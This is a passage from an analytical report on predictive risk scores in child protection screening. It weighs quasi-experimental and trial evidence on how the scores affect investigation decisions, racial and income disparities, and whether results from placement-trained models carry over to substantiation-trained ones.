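In another western US county, a technical problem hid placement scores from teams in afternoon meetings but not in morning ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accident to study the effect of the scores. They report that teams with access investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of the families they accepted to a less intrusive track. They found no such effect for high-risk families, and the effects faded over time even as teams consulted the score more often. Vaithianathan works at the centre that developed the Colorado tool.

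These results are much less certain than the trial's. The abstract describes comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed once the tool arrived, which would remove any constant difference between them. But Haim and Vaithianathan say in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. The study instead mostly compares mornings with afternoons after the tool arrived, and these differed in other ways. Morning teams accepted 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, and they received different proportions of reports from medical staff and relatives. Controlling for such differences reduced the estimated effect on low-risk reports from 13 percentage points to 7.

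The display itself may have influenced teams' decisions. The screen changed from orange to red when a family's risk passed from "high" to "very high", and teams were more likely to investigate families just above that line than those just below it. Families on either side of the line have almost the same predicted risk, so a small error in the label could change how a team treats them. Haim and Vaithianathan found no effect at most of the other colour changes.

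The caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts likewise paid attention mainly to extreme scores and seldom changed a decision to match one. The notes from Colorado suggest that teams can use the score more productively, as a prompt to ask what is new. Both accounts can be true, since a team can learn from discussing a score it decides not to follow.

Haim and Vaithianathan also cite two studies of tools used later, during investigations. One found that investigations of low-income families increased in some counties of a state, while disparities shrank in others. The other, covering 121 counties, found smaller racial gaps but possibly more interventions in low-income families. Income could therefore be a problem even where a tool reduces racial disparities, as it was when Grimon and Mills simulated decisions made by score alone.

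### What carries over to substantiation

All the field studies here concern scores trained mainly on placement. The New Zealand study is the only outside check here on a score trained on substantiation, and it scored infants in the general population. A hotline has the harder task of distinguishing among children who have already been reported. High-scoring infants in New Zealand might have died more often largely because their families were poorer than most. If so, the score would be much less help in choosing between two poor families who have both been reported.

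The benefit in Colorado might well carry over to a substantiation score. If it came from summarising a family's history, a score built from the same history should give much the same summary. Workers in Colorado also did not investigate families more often for having high scores, so any bias in the ranking had little chance to affect who was investigated. A substantiation score used that way would probably be fairly safe too.

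The results on race are harder to transfer to a model trained on substantiation. Allegheny's racial gap narrowed most where the tool's rule made investigation the default, and in those cases the ranking decides which families get a visit. A model trained on substantiation would rank different families highest. In the modelling experiments on Allegheny's records, the placement model was poor at identifying substantiated cases, which shows that the two labels do not select the same children. It is unknown whether the same rule would narrow or widen the gap if it used a substantiation score.

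Researchers would not need a new trial to find out which label tracks harm better. Allegheny and Colorado already have child protection records linked to hospital records. A team could use them to make the comparison suggested for Michigan, training one model on each label and then looking at later injuries among the children flagged by only one model. Children flagged by both models would be left out because their injuries can't show which label is better.

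Measuring how a substantiation score affects decisions would require an experiment. New York City's agency considers such an experiment infeasible for its severe-harm model, but the Colorado county ran one for 17 months, during which every family in the control group got the same team discussion as before.
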